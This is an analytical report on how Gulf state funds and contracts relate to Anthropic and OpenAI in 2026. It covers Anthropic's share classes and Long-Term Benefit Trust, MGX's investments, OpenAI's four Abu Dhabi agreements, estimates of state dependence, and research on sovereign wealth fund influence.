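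Amodei's prediction that "dictators" would profit has therefore come true, at least on paper, though some of the gain may belong to MGX's foreign investors rather than to Abu Dhabi's rulers.

The profit could also weaken Amodei's distinction, because Abu Dhabi can spend money from shares on data centres. $20 billion would pay for roughly 500 megawatts at Epoch AI's estimate of $7.6 billion for the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE. But Abu Dhabi already had plenty of money. Until July 2026 it lacked permission to buy enough American chips, and Anthropic's share price has no effect on that. Anyone who objects to enriching the UAE's rulers has a moral reason to object to the profit, but it probably adds little to the country's AI capacity.

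#### Open to any shareholder

A listed company can't choose who buys its shares on the market. Anthropic reportedly refused Saudi money in 2024, but Saudi Arabia's PIF can now buy its shares through a broker. American rules generally require investors to disclose stakes above 5% of a company's voting shares, but a smaller holding may attract little notice.

Such purchases give a state fund less soft power than a private round did. When PIF or MGX buys shares from another investor, Anthropic receives nothing and has no reason to be grateful. Anthropic could still sell new shares to a state fund, but it could also sell them to thousands of other investors. On the day of the listing, Amodei said the stronger finances would help Anthropic do the right thing, and promised, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure."

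### Who controls the votes

The prospectus describes five classes of shares, which separate profit rights from voting rights. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* give the main terms.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, 49.9% in total on most matters | Yes |
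| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few special matters | No |

The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the prospectus as calling the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The founders decide by majority how to vote the single Class F share, so four of them can win most shareholder votes even if every other investor opposes them. A state fund with 2% of the Class A shares would have about 1% of the total vote.

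The founders also own Class A stock, which, unlike the Class F share, gives them a financial interest in the share price. Their holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion shares, including some options, or about 13% of the shares outstanding after the listing.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic and expertise in subjects such as AI safety and national security. It can't dismiss Amodei, but the directors it elects could. The Trust's Class T shares carry no general vote on other shareholder matters, so it could keep out a Gulf investor only through those directors.

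thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, and that it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, Anthropic's independence from investors rests largely on the founders' judgement. The structure stops a state fund from outvoting them. It would not stop them from pleasing a fund because they wanted its money, and it was a founder who decided to seek Gulf capital in 2025.

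Anthropic's legal form gives its founders some help if they want to refuse a Gulf contract. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' returns against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. In its prospectus, it warns investors that this duty may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. Directors who turned down a lucrative contract on safety grounds would have a defence against complaints that they had sacrificed profits.

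The founders' control is not permanent. If, for 90 days in a row, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the Class F share, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F and Class E shares disappear. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder.

The Trust would normally still elect most directors after that. But on other matters, Class A holders would gain the votes the founders had held, so a fund with 2% of the Class A shares would have about 2% of the vote instead of 1%. That would be too little to control anything, though several such funds voting together could affect a close vote.

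## OpenAI's Emirati investors and the Abu Dhabi agreements of November 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply AI to Abu Dhabi's government, its state oil company, a state investor and G42. OpenAI already relied on the emirate for capital and a site, and was trying to raise billions of dollars at the time, partly from Emirati funds.

### MGX's shares in OpenAI

MGX has bought OpenAI shares on at least four occasions. The price it paid is not public for any of them.

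| Date | Shares sold | OpenAI's valuation | MGX's reported role |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion of new shares | $157 billion | Participant |
| October 2025 | $6.6 billion of employees' shares | $500 billion | Participant |
| March 2026 | $122 billion of new shares | $852 billion | Co-leader or participant |
| November 2026 | First $11 billion of a larger round | $1.25 trillion | Participant |

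The purchase in October 2025 gave OpenAI no cash, because the sellers were current and former employees.

MGX appears to have bought at most 1.4% of OpenAI in the March 2026 funding round. According to Nairametrics, Amazon had committed $50 billion in February, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. Adding the round's full $122 billion to that valuation gives exactly the $852 billion reported in March, so the three companies' $110 billion was evidently part of the round. All the other investors, including MGX, Temasek and Andreessen Horowitz, therefore put in about $12 billion combined, which is 1.4% of $852 billion.

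As with Anthropic, reports on these rounds don't mention any special rights for MGX. In 2024, OpenAI reportedly asked investors not to fund rivals such as Anthropic and xAI. MGX later bought shares in both, so either the request wasn't binding or OpenAI allowed an exception.

The $7 billion that MGX committed to Stargate in the United States does not count toward its investment in OpenAI shares, because Stargate is a separate venture and a stake in it carries no votes in OpenAI. MGX's interests in the two can also conflict, since high charges for Stargate's computing capacity would benefit Stargate's owners but hurt OpenAI's shareholders.

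### The funding round of late 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI set out to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Ludlow, Torrence and colleagues report in *OpenAI in talks with UAE funds, BlackRock for $30 billion funding round* that Emirati funds, including MGX, discussed forming a syndicate to anchor the round by committing early, which would encourage others to invest. The asset manager BlackRock was considering investing alongside them. The Emirati funds discussed investing $10 billion, which is as much as MGX plans to invest in all companies in a typical year and would have bought about 0.7% of OpenAI.

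The syndicate's support could have been worth more to OpenAI than that percentage suggests. OpenAI presented $1.4 trillion as a fixed price before it had a lead investor, instead of negotiating the price with one. A large early commitment would have shown other buyers that someone was willing to pay that much.

OpenAI could not get that price because investors had become more worried about spending on data centres and about new obstacles to building them after the American midterm elections, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. By 6 November OpenAI had received about $11 billion at the lower valuation, and it hoped to reach as much as $20 billion within weeks. Two investors told Reuters that OpenAI had originally sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to CNA. Adding $30 billion of new money to the $1.4 trillion figure, which excludes it, closes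 less than a third of the gap between the two accounts.

The Emirati share of the $11 billion is not public. NDTV names Coatue and T. Rowe Price, two American investment firms, as contributors to the first payment, but says only that the Emirati syndicate joined the round. Some or all of the syndicate's money may therefore have been due later.

Reports conflict on how much OpenAI raised. On 12 November CNBC reported that it had raised $15 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine. On 1 December *«أوبن إيه آي» تواجه صعوبة في جمع 20 مليار دولار*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, still put the completed part at about $11 billion and cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had extended the deadline for investors. CNBC's figure may include promised money as well as cash received. About $11 billion is the safer figure for money received, and the round was still open in early December.

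Investors objected most to OpenAI's losses. Its operating loss in the latest quarter was about $13.5 billion including employees' share awards, against $567 million at Anthropic. Some were also annoyed that OpenAI had presented the lower valuation as a benefit to them, and critics questioned its annualised revenue figures, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*. OpenAI replied that annualised revenue had risen 70% in the third quarter and that the number of its business customers had doubled. It forecasts revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. A valuation of $1.25 trillion is about 36 times the 2026 forecast, so the price makes sense only to investors who expect roughly the growth OpenAI predicts.

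The shortage of other buyers improved the Emirati funds' bargaining position. Their $10 billion would have been a third of the original round but half of a $20 billion one, if they were still willing to invest that much.

### What OpenAI signed on 2 November

Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, Abu Dhabi's crown prince, met Sam Altman and then watched the signing of four agreements. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* carries most of the official statement. Infobae points out that the statement gives no amount for any of the contracts.

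| OpenAI's partners | Purpose | Where it runs | Who makes the final decision | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNOC and Inception42 | Plan oil and gas fields, then connect production with trading | G42's computers in the UAE | Human experts oversee major decisions | Several years |
| Mubadala and Inception42 | Analyse investments and risks | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Abu Dhabi government | Check applications against regulations | Data centres in the UAE | Officials | Not stated |
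| Inception42 | Bring OpenAI's models to government, business and education | Not stated | Depends on the customer's system | Five years |

Inception42 is a subsidiary of G42. Only the government system was reported to be in use at the time of the signing.

#### ADNOC

ADNOC will use OpenAI Frontier, a platform launched in February 2026 that companies use to build and manage AI agents. Agents are programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal. ADNOC's agents will combine OpenAI's models with its own industrial data. They will first help plan how to develop oil and gas fields, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*.

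Such a plan covers decisions such as where to drill and what equipment to build. ADNOC, the customer, says the system could produce a complete plan in hours instead of months, but no published test supports this forecast. The time saved will depend on how long engineers need to check the result, because an error in a field plan can be very expensive.

ADNOC also wants to connect production, refining, sales and trading, and to have agents estimate prices and profit margins before the oil leaves the ground. Human experts will oversee major decisions, but the companies have not said which decisions count as major. A trader who relies on an agent's forecasts for hundreds of routine sales may leave much of the judgment to the agent, even if no single sale counts as major.

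The agreement also includes staff training and cybersecurity work through OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme. The companies have not disclosed the price or when ADNOC will start using the system.

#### Mubadala

Mubadala, Inception42 and OpenAI agreed to use AI to analyse investments, find opportunities and assess risks. According to the official account, the system supports "more informed investment decisions". This suggests that Mubadala's staff will still make the decisions, but the account contains no explicit promise that they will.

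Mubadala backs MGX, so Mubadala's analysts could use an OpenAI model to assess OpenAI or a competitor. They might also give the model confidential documents from companies that compete with OpenAI. Contract terms can keep such documents away from OpenAI's staff and out of its training data, but the terms here are secret.

#### Machine-Readable Government

The Abu Dhabi government and OpenAI call their project the world's first "AI-native" Machine-Readable Government initiative. Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement runs it, and the only working pilot is at the emirate's food safety authority.

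The project turns a chosen set of regulations into a form that software can apply. For example, a rule might require every shipment of poultry to have a health certificate issued within the past 30 days. The software would store this as conditions on the product, the document and its date. A model would then read an importer's application and compare it with the conditions. It might report that the certificate is 41 days old and cite the rule this breaks. An official would decide whether to let the shipment in.

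Linking each assessment to a rule is a good safeguard because the official can check the reasoning without knowing how the model works. But a busy official may approve whatever the software recommends. To judge the pilot, outsiders would need its error rate, the number of recommendations that officials overrule, and a comparison with the old process, but the official statement includes none of these.

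The model's real-time inference, the running of a finished model, takes place on chips in Emirati data centres under what OpenAI calls UAE inference residency. The weights of at least one OpenAI model must therefore be in the country, though the statement doesn't identify the model. The data centres are probably not at Stargate UAE, which was apparently still under construction. The promise covers only where the computing happens, not where OpenAI stores applications and records or whether a site abroad would take over if the war disabled the local ones.

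#### Inception42

The five-year pact is mainly a partnership to sell to large Emirati organisations. OpenAI will supply models and engineers, and Inception42 will supply consultants and its experience of building AI systems for customers.

The National describes the pact as one to adopt OpenAI's Frontier platform, whereas the official text refers to "frontier AI" in general. The difference could affect revenue, because a commitment to the platform would tie customers to an OpenAI product, while a general promise to encourage AI might not require them to buy anything. The companies have not disclosed any minimum purchase, how they will divide the revenue, or whether Inception42 may also sell competing models.

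Inception42 is a party to three of the four agreements. G42 is therefore an intermediary between OpenAI and most of these Emirati customers, much as SAP is in Germany, and may keep part of what they pay.

### Were the contracts and the capital linked?

Infobae, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI wanted commitments from investors before Anthropic's listing in mid-November. Altman signed the agreements two weeks before the listing, and OpenAI had its first $11 billion four days after he signed.

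The timing has ordinary explanations, however. Altman was in Abu Dhabi for ADIPEC, the UAE's biggest oil show, which is an obvious place for ADNOC to announce a deal. The food-import pilot was already running, so officials must have agreed to that work earlier. Altman had discussed wider cooperation with the UAE's president in September 2025 (Menon, *UAE President receives OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). MGX had also bought OpenAI shares two years before the four agreements.

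EconoTimes' *OpenAI Has $11 Billion Secured* (2026) reported on 31 October that OpenAI had already secured $11 billion and expected Emirati investors to anchor the round. If the report is right, the public signing ceremony two days later did not bring in that money, though the private negotiations before it could have helped.

Both sides surely knew about the funding talks when they signed, and each may have hoped that goodwill in one negotiation would help in the other. But no public evidence establishes the much stronger claim that one deal was a condition of the other. OpenAI has accepted conditional funding before. In February, Amazon made $35 billion of its investment conditional on OpenAI going public or creating artificial general intelligence, according to Kommersant's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. But those conditions concerned OpenAI's own milestones rather than a purchase by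 Amazon.

Any of the following would be good evidence of a link:

- a share agreement or side letter that let the Emirati funds withdraw if OpenAI did not sign the contracts
- messages or minutes in which negotiators offered a contract in return for an investment, or the reverse
- contract prices far above what unconnected customers pay for similar services
- better terms for the Emirati funds than for other investors in the same round.

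OpenAI may have to publish some of this if it lists its shares in 2027. But American disclosure rules on deals with related parties mainly cover directors, senior executives, their families and holders of more than 5% of the voting shares. MGX probably holds less than that, so its connection to ADNOC or Mubadala might not trigger the rules.

Abu Dhabi would gain little by buying AI it didn't want to raise the value of its shares. If investors valued OpenAI's new revenue at the same multiple of 36, a contract worth $100 million a year would add $3.6 billion to its valuation. An investor with 1% would gain $36 million on paper, about a third of the first year's bill. OpenAI would gain more, because it could show the contract to every other potential investor. The more likely concern is therefore that OpenAI offered Abu Dhabi unusually good terms to get customers and capital, rather than that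 Abu Dhabi overpaid.

### One ruling family in several roles

Sheikh Khaled, the president's son, chairs the council that runs Abu Dhabi's government, which is OpenAI's customer for the permit system. His uncle Sheikh Tahnoun chairs MGX, an OpenAI shareholder, and controls G42, which is building Stargate UAE and supplies the computers for ADNOC's agents. The emirate owns ADNOC and Mubadala. Both sheikhs and the chairman of the Department of Government Enablement attended Altman's 2025 meeting with the president.

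If MGX, ADNOC and the data centre had separate owners, a dispute over one contract would usually affect only that contract. Suppose an Abu Dhabi agency asked for a tool to search residents' messages for criticism of the government, and OpenAI refused because its rules forbid mass surveillance. The agency could cancel its contract, but Abu Dhabi's rulers could also keep MGX out of the next funding round, end ADNOC's agreement or slow work on the data centre.

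The agreements also spread OpenAI's commercial risk less than deals with four unrelated customers would, because a serious quarrel with Abu Dhabi's rulers could end all the agreements at once.

OpenAI has some leverage of its own. Damaging the company would reduce the value of MGX's stake and could leave G42 without the main tenant for its new buildings. An agency that had reorganised its work around OpenAI's models would find it expensive to change supplier. Abu Dhabi's institutions also do not all have the same interests. MGX manages money for foreign investors who expect a return, and ADNOC's managers have to produce oil at a profit. There is no publicly known case of Abu Dhabi using one of these roles to get its way in another, but such pressure could easily stay private.

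### What OpenAI's governance can prevent

OpenAI's structure makes it very hard for an investor to take control by buying shares. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the business has been a public benefit corporation, and only the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, can appoint its directors. The Foundation can also remove them. A Gulf fund could therefore double its stake without gaining the right to choose any directors.

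Other shareholders also have much larger stakes than the Emirati funds. After the restructuring, Microsoft owned about 27% of the business and the Foundation about 26%, though new shares have since reduced both percentages. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank each committed more in February 2026 than the Emirati syndicate discussed investing in October.

OpenAI made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware to win approval for its restructuring. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation can require safety measures and stop the release of a model. If MGX demanded that OpenAI put a dangerous model in Abu Dhabi, the directors would have to ignore any financial loss to shareholders from refusing.

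These protections are much weaker against commercial pressure that nobody describes as a safety matter. OpenAI's executives negotiate contracts and funding, and a permit system or an oil-trading agent may never come before the safety committee. The Foundation also has reason to want the next funding round to succeed, because most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares. Most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so the people who supervise the business also help to run it.

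Anthropic's founders can outvote its investors, whereas OpenAI relies on the Foundation's directors to resist them. Neither arrangement makes either company less eager for a fund's money. OpenAI could reduce that problem by requiring directors who aren't involved in fundraising to approve any large contract with an institution connected to a shareholder. It could also show those directors the prices that unconnected customers pay, so they could spot a discount meant to attract investment.

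## How much the labs depend on foreign states

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how much it receives from foreign states, so any estimate has to combine official filings, company claims and leaks.

| Basis | Figures used here |
|---|---|
| Audited accounts | Anthropic's revenue for 2025 ($4.6 billion) |
| Regulatory filings, probably unaudited | Anthropic's revenue for 2026, capital raised and computing commitments |
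| Company claims | OpenAI's revenue for 2025 ($13.1 billion), the size of its earlier funding rounds, both labs' planned computing capacity, MGX's gain on its Anthropic shares |
| Unnamed sources or leaked documents | GIC's investment in Anthropic, the $10 billion Emirati funds discussed putting into OpenAI, the $11 billion OpenAI received in November, OpenAI's forecasts |

There is no public audited figure for state investment in Anthropic or OpenAI. An American prospectus must include audited accounts for past full years, but its quarterly figures are usually unaudited. Anthropic can still face lawsuits if its quarterly figures are wrong, which makes them more reliable than OpenAI's claims.

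### Revenue

No foreign government contract with OpenAI has a published price. The best basis for a guess is ADNOC, which has given ChatGPT Enterprise to more than 40,000 employees and calls this the largest such deployment in the Middle East and North Africa, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *ADNOC Makes AI History With OpenAI and G42 Partnership* (2026). At an assumed $60 per person per month:

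- 40,000 × $60 × 12 = $28.8 million a year.
- $28.8 million ÷ $35 billion, OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2026, = 0.08%.

The agents that ADNOC agreed to use in November will cost extra. Even if they brought OpenAI $100 million a year, that would be 0.3% of its 2026 revenue forecast. OpenAI would need 35 contracts of that size to get a tenth of its 2026 revenue from states, and 105 to get a tenth of the $105 billion it forecasts for 2027.

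Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times, and $16.96 billion in the third quarter, according to Financial Express, for a nine-month total of about $33.3 billion. A foreign contract worth $100 million a year would have supplied $75 million of that total, or about 0.2%. Anthropic's founders say in their letter to investors that the company works with US allies and with American federal and state agencies, in areas from child services to intelligence collection. The passages quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026) give no amounts.

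Anthropic's dispute with the US government offers some evidence of how much the company needs state customers. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company would not allow its use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic says its position cost it revenue, but its quarterly revenue rose from about $4.7 billion at the start of the year to $16.96 billion in the third quarter. This evidence is limited because some federal work evidently continued or resumed.

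These estimates leave out indirect sales. A Gulf ministry that uses Claude through Microsoft's cloud may not appear as Anthropic's customer. The two labs also count such sales differently. OpenAI reports revenue after deducting its partners' share, and has accused Anthropic of inflating revenue by counting the full price of contracts that cloud companies resell, according to EnterpriseAM's *MGX comes back for OpenAI’s latest funding round* (2026). Anthropic says it follows established accounting practice. If a cloud company kept 20% of a $100 million contract, OpenAI would report $80 million and Anthropic $100 million. Neither problem is likely to raise the share from a fraction of 1% to a large one.

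### Capital raised so far

The amounts that state funds put into OpenAI are secret, but subtracting other investors' known contributions from a round's total gives an upper limit. The round that closed in March 2026 raised $122 billion. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had committed $110 billion of that in February, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round* that individuals supplied over $3 billion more. That leaves at most $9 billion for all other investors, including MGX and Temasek.

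| OpenAI's round | Total | Most that state funds could have supplied |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $6.6 billion |
| March 2025 | $40 billion | None reported |
| March 2026 | $122 billion | $9 billion |
| November 2026, first payment | $11 billion | $11 billion |
| All four | $179.6 billion | $26.6 billion |

State funds therefore supplied at most $26.6 billion of the $179.6 billion, or 15%. The true share must be lower, because private investors also paid into these rounds. For example, the American firm Thrive led the 2024 round, according to NZ Herald's *OpenAI gets US$6.6 billion in new funding, valuing company at US$157 billion*. If state funds supplied a third of the $26.6 billion, they put in about $8.9 billion, or 5% of the total.

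The total also includes $35 billion that Amazon will pay only if certain conditions are met. Excluding it raises the ceiling to 18% and the estimate to 6%. The calculation assumes the March 2025 round included no state money because TechRider.ro's *OpenAI strânge 40 de miliarde de dolari* lists SoftBank and several American investors but no state fund. That list may be incomplete.

For Anthropic, the only reported amount is GIC's $4.5 billion or more.

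Comparing MGX's gain with GIC's gives an estimate of MGX's investment. In *‘IPO and beyond’*, Chong puts GIC's stake at about $15 billion at the offer price of $83.

- At the first day's closing price of $97.17, GIC's stake was worth $15 billion × 97.17 ÷ 83 = $17.6 billion.
- Its gain was $17.6 billion − $4.5 billion = $13.1 billion, or about $2.90 for each dollar invested.
- MGX put its own gain at roughly $20 billion. At the same rate, it had invested $20 billion ÷ 2.9 = $6.9 billion.

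MGX may have invested more than this, since it is not reported to have joined the September 2025 round, when GIC could buy at a much lower valuation. Maceda reports in *Qatar backs US firm Anthropic's $13bln fundraise* that Qatar's QIA confirmed it joined that round but did not disclose how much it invested. Temasek is also a shareholder. The last row below assumes that QIA and Temasek invested $5 billion in total.

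| State money counted | Share of the $141.1 billion raised by June 2026 | Share of $246.5 billion, including the November listing |
|---|---|---|
| GIC's $4.5 billion | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| With $6.9 billion from MGX | 8.1% | 4.6% |
| With another $5 billion from QIA and Temasek | 11.6% | 6.7% |

The $246.5 billion includes the $79.4 billion Anthropic expected from its public offering and the $26 billion private placement. The last column leaves out any shares that state funds bought in the offering, because the amounts are unknown. It also leaves out Mubadala's purchase of FTX's shares, because Anthropic received nothing from it.

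American technology companies matter much more to Anthropic's finances than foreign states do. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion and agreed in April to invest up to $20 billion more, while Google has committed up to $40 billion, according to *From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic* (2026). Together, these come to as much as $73 billion, more than four times the highest estimate of state money in the table.

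### Computing capacity

OpenAI plans much more capacity in the United States than at Stargate UAE. It plans 4.5 gigawatts with Oracle, beyond the first Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. It has also agreed to use 2 gigawatts of capacity running on Amazon's chips, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation*. These two agreements alone total 6.5 gigawatts.

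- First phase in Abu Dhabi: 0.2 ÷ (6.5 + 0.2) = 3%.
- Full cluster: 1 ÷ (6.5 + 1) = 13%.

Both percentages are too high. They assume that OpenAI would use the whole site, which it has not said it will do, and they leave out Abilene, Microsoft and other suppliers. OpenAI has put its total infrastructure commitments at more than $1.4 trillion. Epoch AI's estimate of $37.9 billion for the full cluster is 2.7% of that, though the comparison is loose because the $1.4 trillion may include years of rent as well as construction. OpenAI's share of computing from Abu Dhabi is zero until the site opens, and would probably be between 3% and 13% once the whole gigawatt is running.

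Stargate UAE matters even less for developing new models. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, in Abilene, Texas. Losing the UAE site would reduce OpenAI's capacity to serve customers in the region, but the company could still train a successor in Texas.

Anthropic has no announced share of Stargate UAE. It secured about 10 gigawatts of computing capacity in the summer of 2026, Hindustan Times reports. If Anthropic had rented the UAE site instead of OpenAI, the first phase would have added 2% to that capacity, and the whole cluster 10%. Anthropic's largest commitments are to American companies. Its prospectus, as quoted by thezvi, lists $111 billion for Google's cloud, $110 billion for Amazon's and $31 billion for Microsoft's, which Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. The state fund GIC has a role in Anthropic's computing through Theseus, a data-centre company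 it part-owns, but that capacity is in the United States.

### The next round

The percentages for capital measure average dependence, the share of the money raised so far that came from states. A lab deciding whether to refuse a state fund's request has to consider marginal dependence instead, which is how much less it would raise if the fund withdrew, after other investors had reacted.

Suppose a lab wants $20 billion and a state fund offers half.

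- If other investors would happily buy the fund's shares at the same price, the lab loses nothing.
- If they would buy only $6 billion of them, the lab loses $4 billion, or 20% of the round.
- If nobody replaces the fund, and its departure scares away another $3 billion, the lab loses $13 billion. That is more than the fund had offered.

OpenAI's position in late 2026 was closer to the second or third case than the first. Emirati funds had supplied perhaps 5% of its past funding, but they discussed providing $10 billion of a $30 billion round, or 33%, and were meant to anchor it. The round shrank even with their support, which suggests that other investors would not have replaced them at OpenAI's price. OpenAI also sought money from wealthy individuals and small investors, according to NDTV.

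Still, $10 billion of Emirati money would cover only about two months of OpenAI's expected shortfall. The company expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in from 2026 to 2030, or about $4.6 billion a month. If MGX spent its entire planned budget of about $10 billion a year on OpenAI from 2027 to 2030, that would cover 14% of the five-year gap. OpenAI could therefore survive the Emirati funds' withdrawal, provided that other investors did not treat it as a warning.

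Average dependence overstates how much Anthropic needed foreign state money. By June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Without the estimated $11.4 billion from GIC and MGX, it would have had about $120 billion. This assumes Anthropic would have grown just as much without that money, but suppliers may have been more willing to sign long contracts with a company that had so much cash, some of which came from state funds.

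Anthropic also had many other buyers when it listed, and investors ordered several times the shares available. Such orders exaggerate demand, because investors who expect to get only part of an order often ask for more than they want. But Financial Express reports that one American firm, Altimeter, wanted to invest as much as $5 billion, about what GIC had put in over three rounds.

A fund that has invested in a lab may not invest again. In October MGX's board discussed selling some of its holdings to return money to its own investors, according to WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s third board meeting of 2026* (2026). GIC, by contrast, says it intends to keep its Anthropic shares after the listing.

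### What access to public markets changes

A stock-market listing lets a lab sell shares to thousands of investors, so no single fund's refusal matters much. Amazon has also promised OpenAI $35 billion if it meets either of two conditions, one of which is a listing. That is three and a half times the amount the Emirati funds discussed. A listing would therefore give OpenAI much less reason to please any particular state.

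However, public markets are less dependable in a downturn than a patient state fund. In the weeks before Anthropic's listing, chip companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index lost $1.6 trillion in value, and several AI infrastructure companies cancelled or paused their listings, according to EnterpriseAM. Anthropic still listed, but a company with weaker results might have had to wait or accept a low price, and a state fund could have demanded more in return for rescuing it.

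A listing would also give OpenAI's outside critics more information, because listed companies must publish regular accounts. But the accounts may not reveal much about OpenAI's dealings with foreign states. American accounting rules generally require a company to disclose a customer's share of its revenue only when that share is 10% or more, and no known foreign government contract comes close to that.

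### xAI and Humain

xAI took a larger share of one round from a single Gulf company than Anthropic is known to have done. The $3 billion from Saudi Arabia's Humain in February 2026 was part of a $20 billion round, according to Nairametrics. That is 15%, and the Gulf's full share may have been higher, since MGX also owned xAI shares.

Humain is a business partner as well as an investor. In November 2025 the two companies announced plans for a data centre of about 500 megawatts in Saudi Arabia, half the planned size of Stargate UAE. OpenAI has a similar arrangement in Abu Dhabi, where related state bodies supply both capital and a site.

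xAI then merged with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and Humain was due to receive SpaceX shares in exchange for its stake. SpaceX went on to raise $85.7 billion in a public offering, WAM reports. Humain's $3 billion is only 2.8% of that sum and xAI's $20 billion round combined. As with Anthropic, access to the stock market quickly made one state's contribution look small.

The merger also gives Gulf investors an indirect interest in Anthropic's computing. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on capacity from SpaceX, about 13% of its total commitments of $895.4 billion. Abu Dhabi's MGX owns shares in both companies, so it profits from this spending. It has very little power over Anthropic as a result, because a small shareholder in SpaceX can't cut off that capacity.

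### Could state deals replace product revenue?

OpenAI and Anthropic do not depend heavily on foreign states for money. OpenAI would need 350 government contracts, each worth $100 million a year, to replace the $35 billion it expects to earn in 2026. Anthropic earned more from its customers in the third quarter of 2026 than state funds had invested in it in total by June, even by the highest estimate above.

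If its product revenue disappeared, OpenAI would probably struggle to fund itself by selling shares to states every year. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, it could raise $35 billion by selling about 2.8% of the company to state funds, but investors accept that valuation because they expect product revenue to grow quickly. Without that revenue, the same stake would sell for far less. The buyers would also need a lot of money, since $35 billion is about what MGX plans to spend on all companies over three and a half years.

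State money can cover the gap between paying for data centres and earning revenue from them, so it is most valuable to a lab like OpenAI, which has large losses and is not yet publicly listed. It can't keep a lab going for long if customers stop paying.

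## What the dependence does to a safety mission

Foreign states supply a small part of OpenAI's and Anthropic's money, but a small supplier can still have influence when a company has few alternatives. Both labs say their mission is to develop AI safely for the public's benefit. Money, sites and contracts from states could affect that mission in several ways, some of which depend little on the amount of money.

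### Research on dependence and state funds

In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), which set out resource dependence theory, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that organisations tend to comply with whoever controls the resources they need. The pressure is strongest when the resource is essential, the supplier can freely decide who gets it, and there are few other sources.

All three conditions roughly held for OpenAI in late 2026, when it needed capital and few other investors would pay its price. The third no longer held for Anthropic after its listing. But the theory describes a tendency and is hard to test on a single company, because a lab that does what a funder wants may have wanted the same thing anyway.

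Financial economists have studied what happens to companies after sovereign wealth funds buy their shares. They mostly use event studies, which compare the change in a company's share price around an announcement with the change expected from the wider market's movement.

- Dewenter, Han and Malatesta (2010), in *Firm Values and Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments*, examined more than 200 purchases. Share prices rose on average when the funds bought. Over the next three years, more than half of the companies experienced at least one event that suggested monitoring or influence by the fund.
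- Kotter and Lel (2011), in *Friends or Foes?*, looked at several hundred investments and also found a rise in share prices, but no substantial long-run effect on performance or governance. They concluded that the funds behave much like passive institutional investors.
- Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson (2015), in *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount*, compared about 1,000 purchases by state funds with nearly 6,000 by private financial investors. Prices rose less after the state purchases, and the companies' returns on assets and sales growth fell over three years. The discount was larger where a fund took a board seat, or where a fund under strict government control bought a bigger stake.

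These results apply only partly to frontier labs. Reports on MGX, QIA and GIC mention no board seats, so the labs seem to have avoided the arrangement with the clearest evidence of harm. But the studies cover listed companies, which seldom need the same fund to invest again soon. The studies also measure success by share prices and profits, and a lab's profits might rise if a fund persuaded it to spend less on safety.

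### Influence through the next funding round

A lab that expects to raise more money wants its current investors to invest again, so it may avoid decisions they would dislike, even if they never make a threat or state a preference.

OpenAI's funding round in late 2026 is the best case to examine, because Emirati funds were meant to anchor it. Altman travelled to Abu Dhabi that November despite fears of a US attack on Iran and Iranian retaliation. ExxonMobil and Chevron had cancelled their executives' trips for security reasons, according to Infobae's *OpenAI firmó cuatro acuerdos en Abu Dabi mientras busca miles de millones* (2026). The trip suggests that Altman valued the relationship highly, but he also had contracts to sign, and executives from BP and Eni attended the same conference. OpenAI is not publicly known to have changed any safety decision to please an investor.

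A fund can also help a lab in ways unrelated to its next funding round. GIC introduced Anthropic's managers to senior business leaders and helped the company expand abroad, according to Chong. It also invested in Ode, a company that helps businesses deploy Anthropic's technology. This help gives GIC more that it could withhold from Anthropic.

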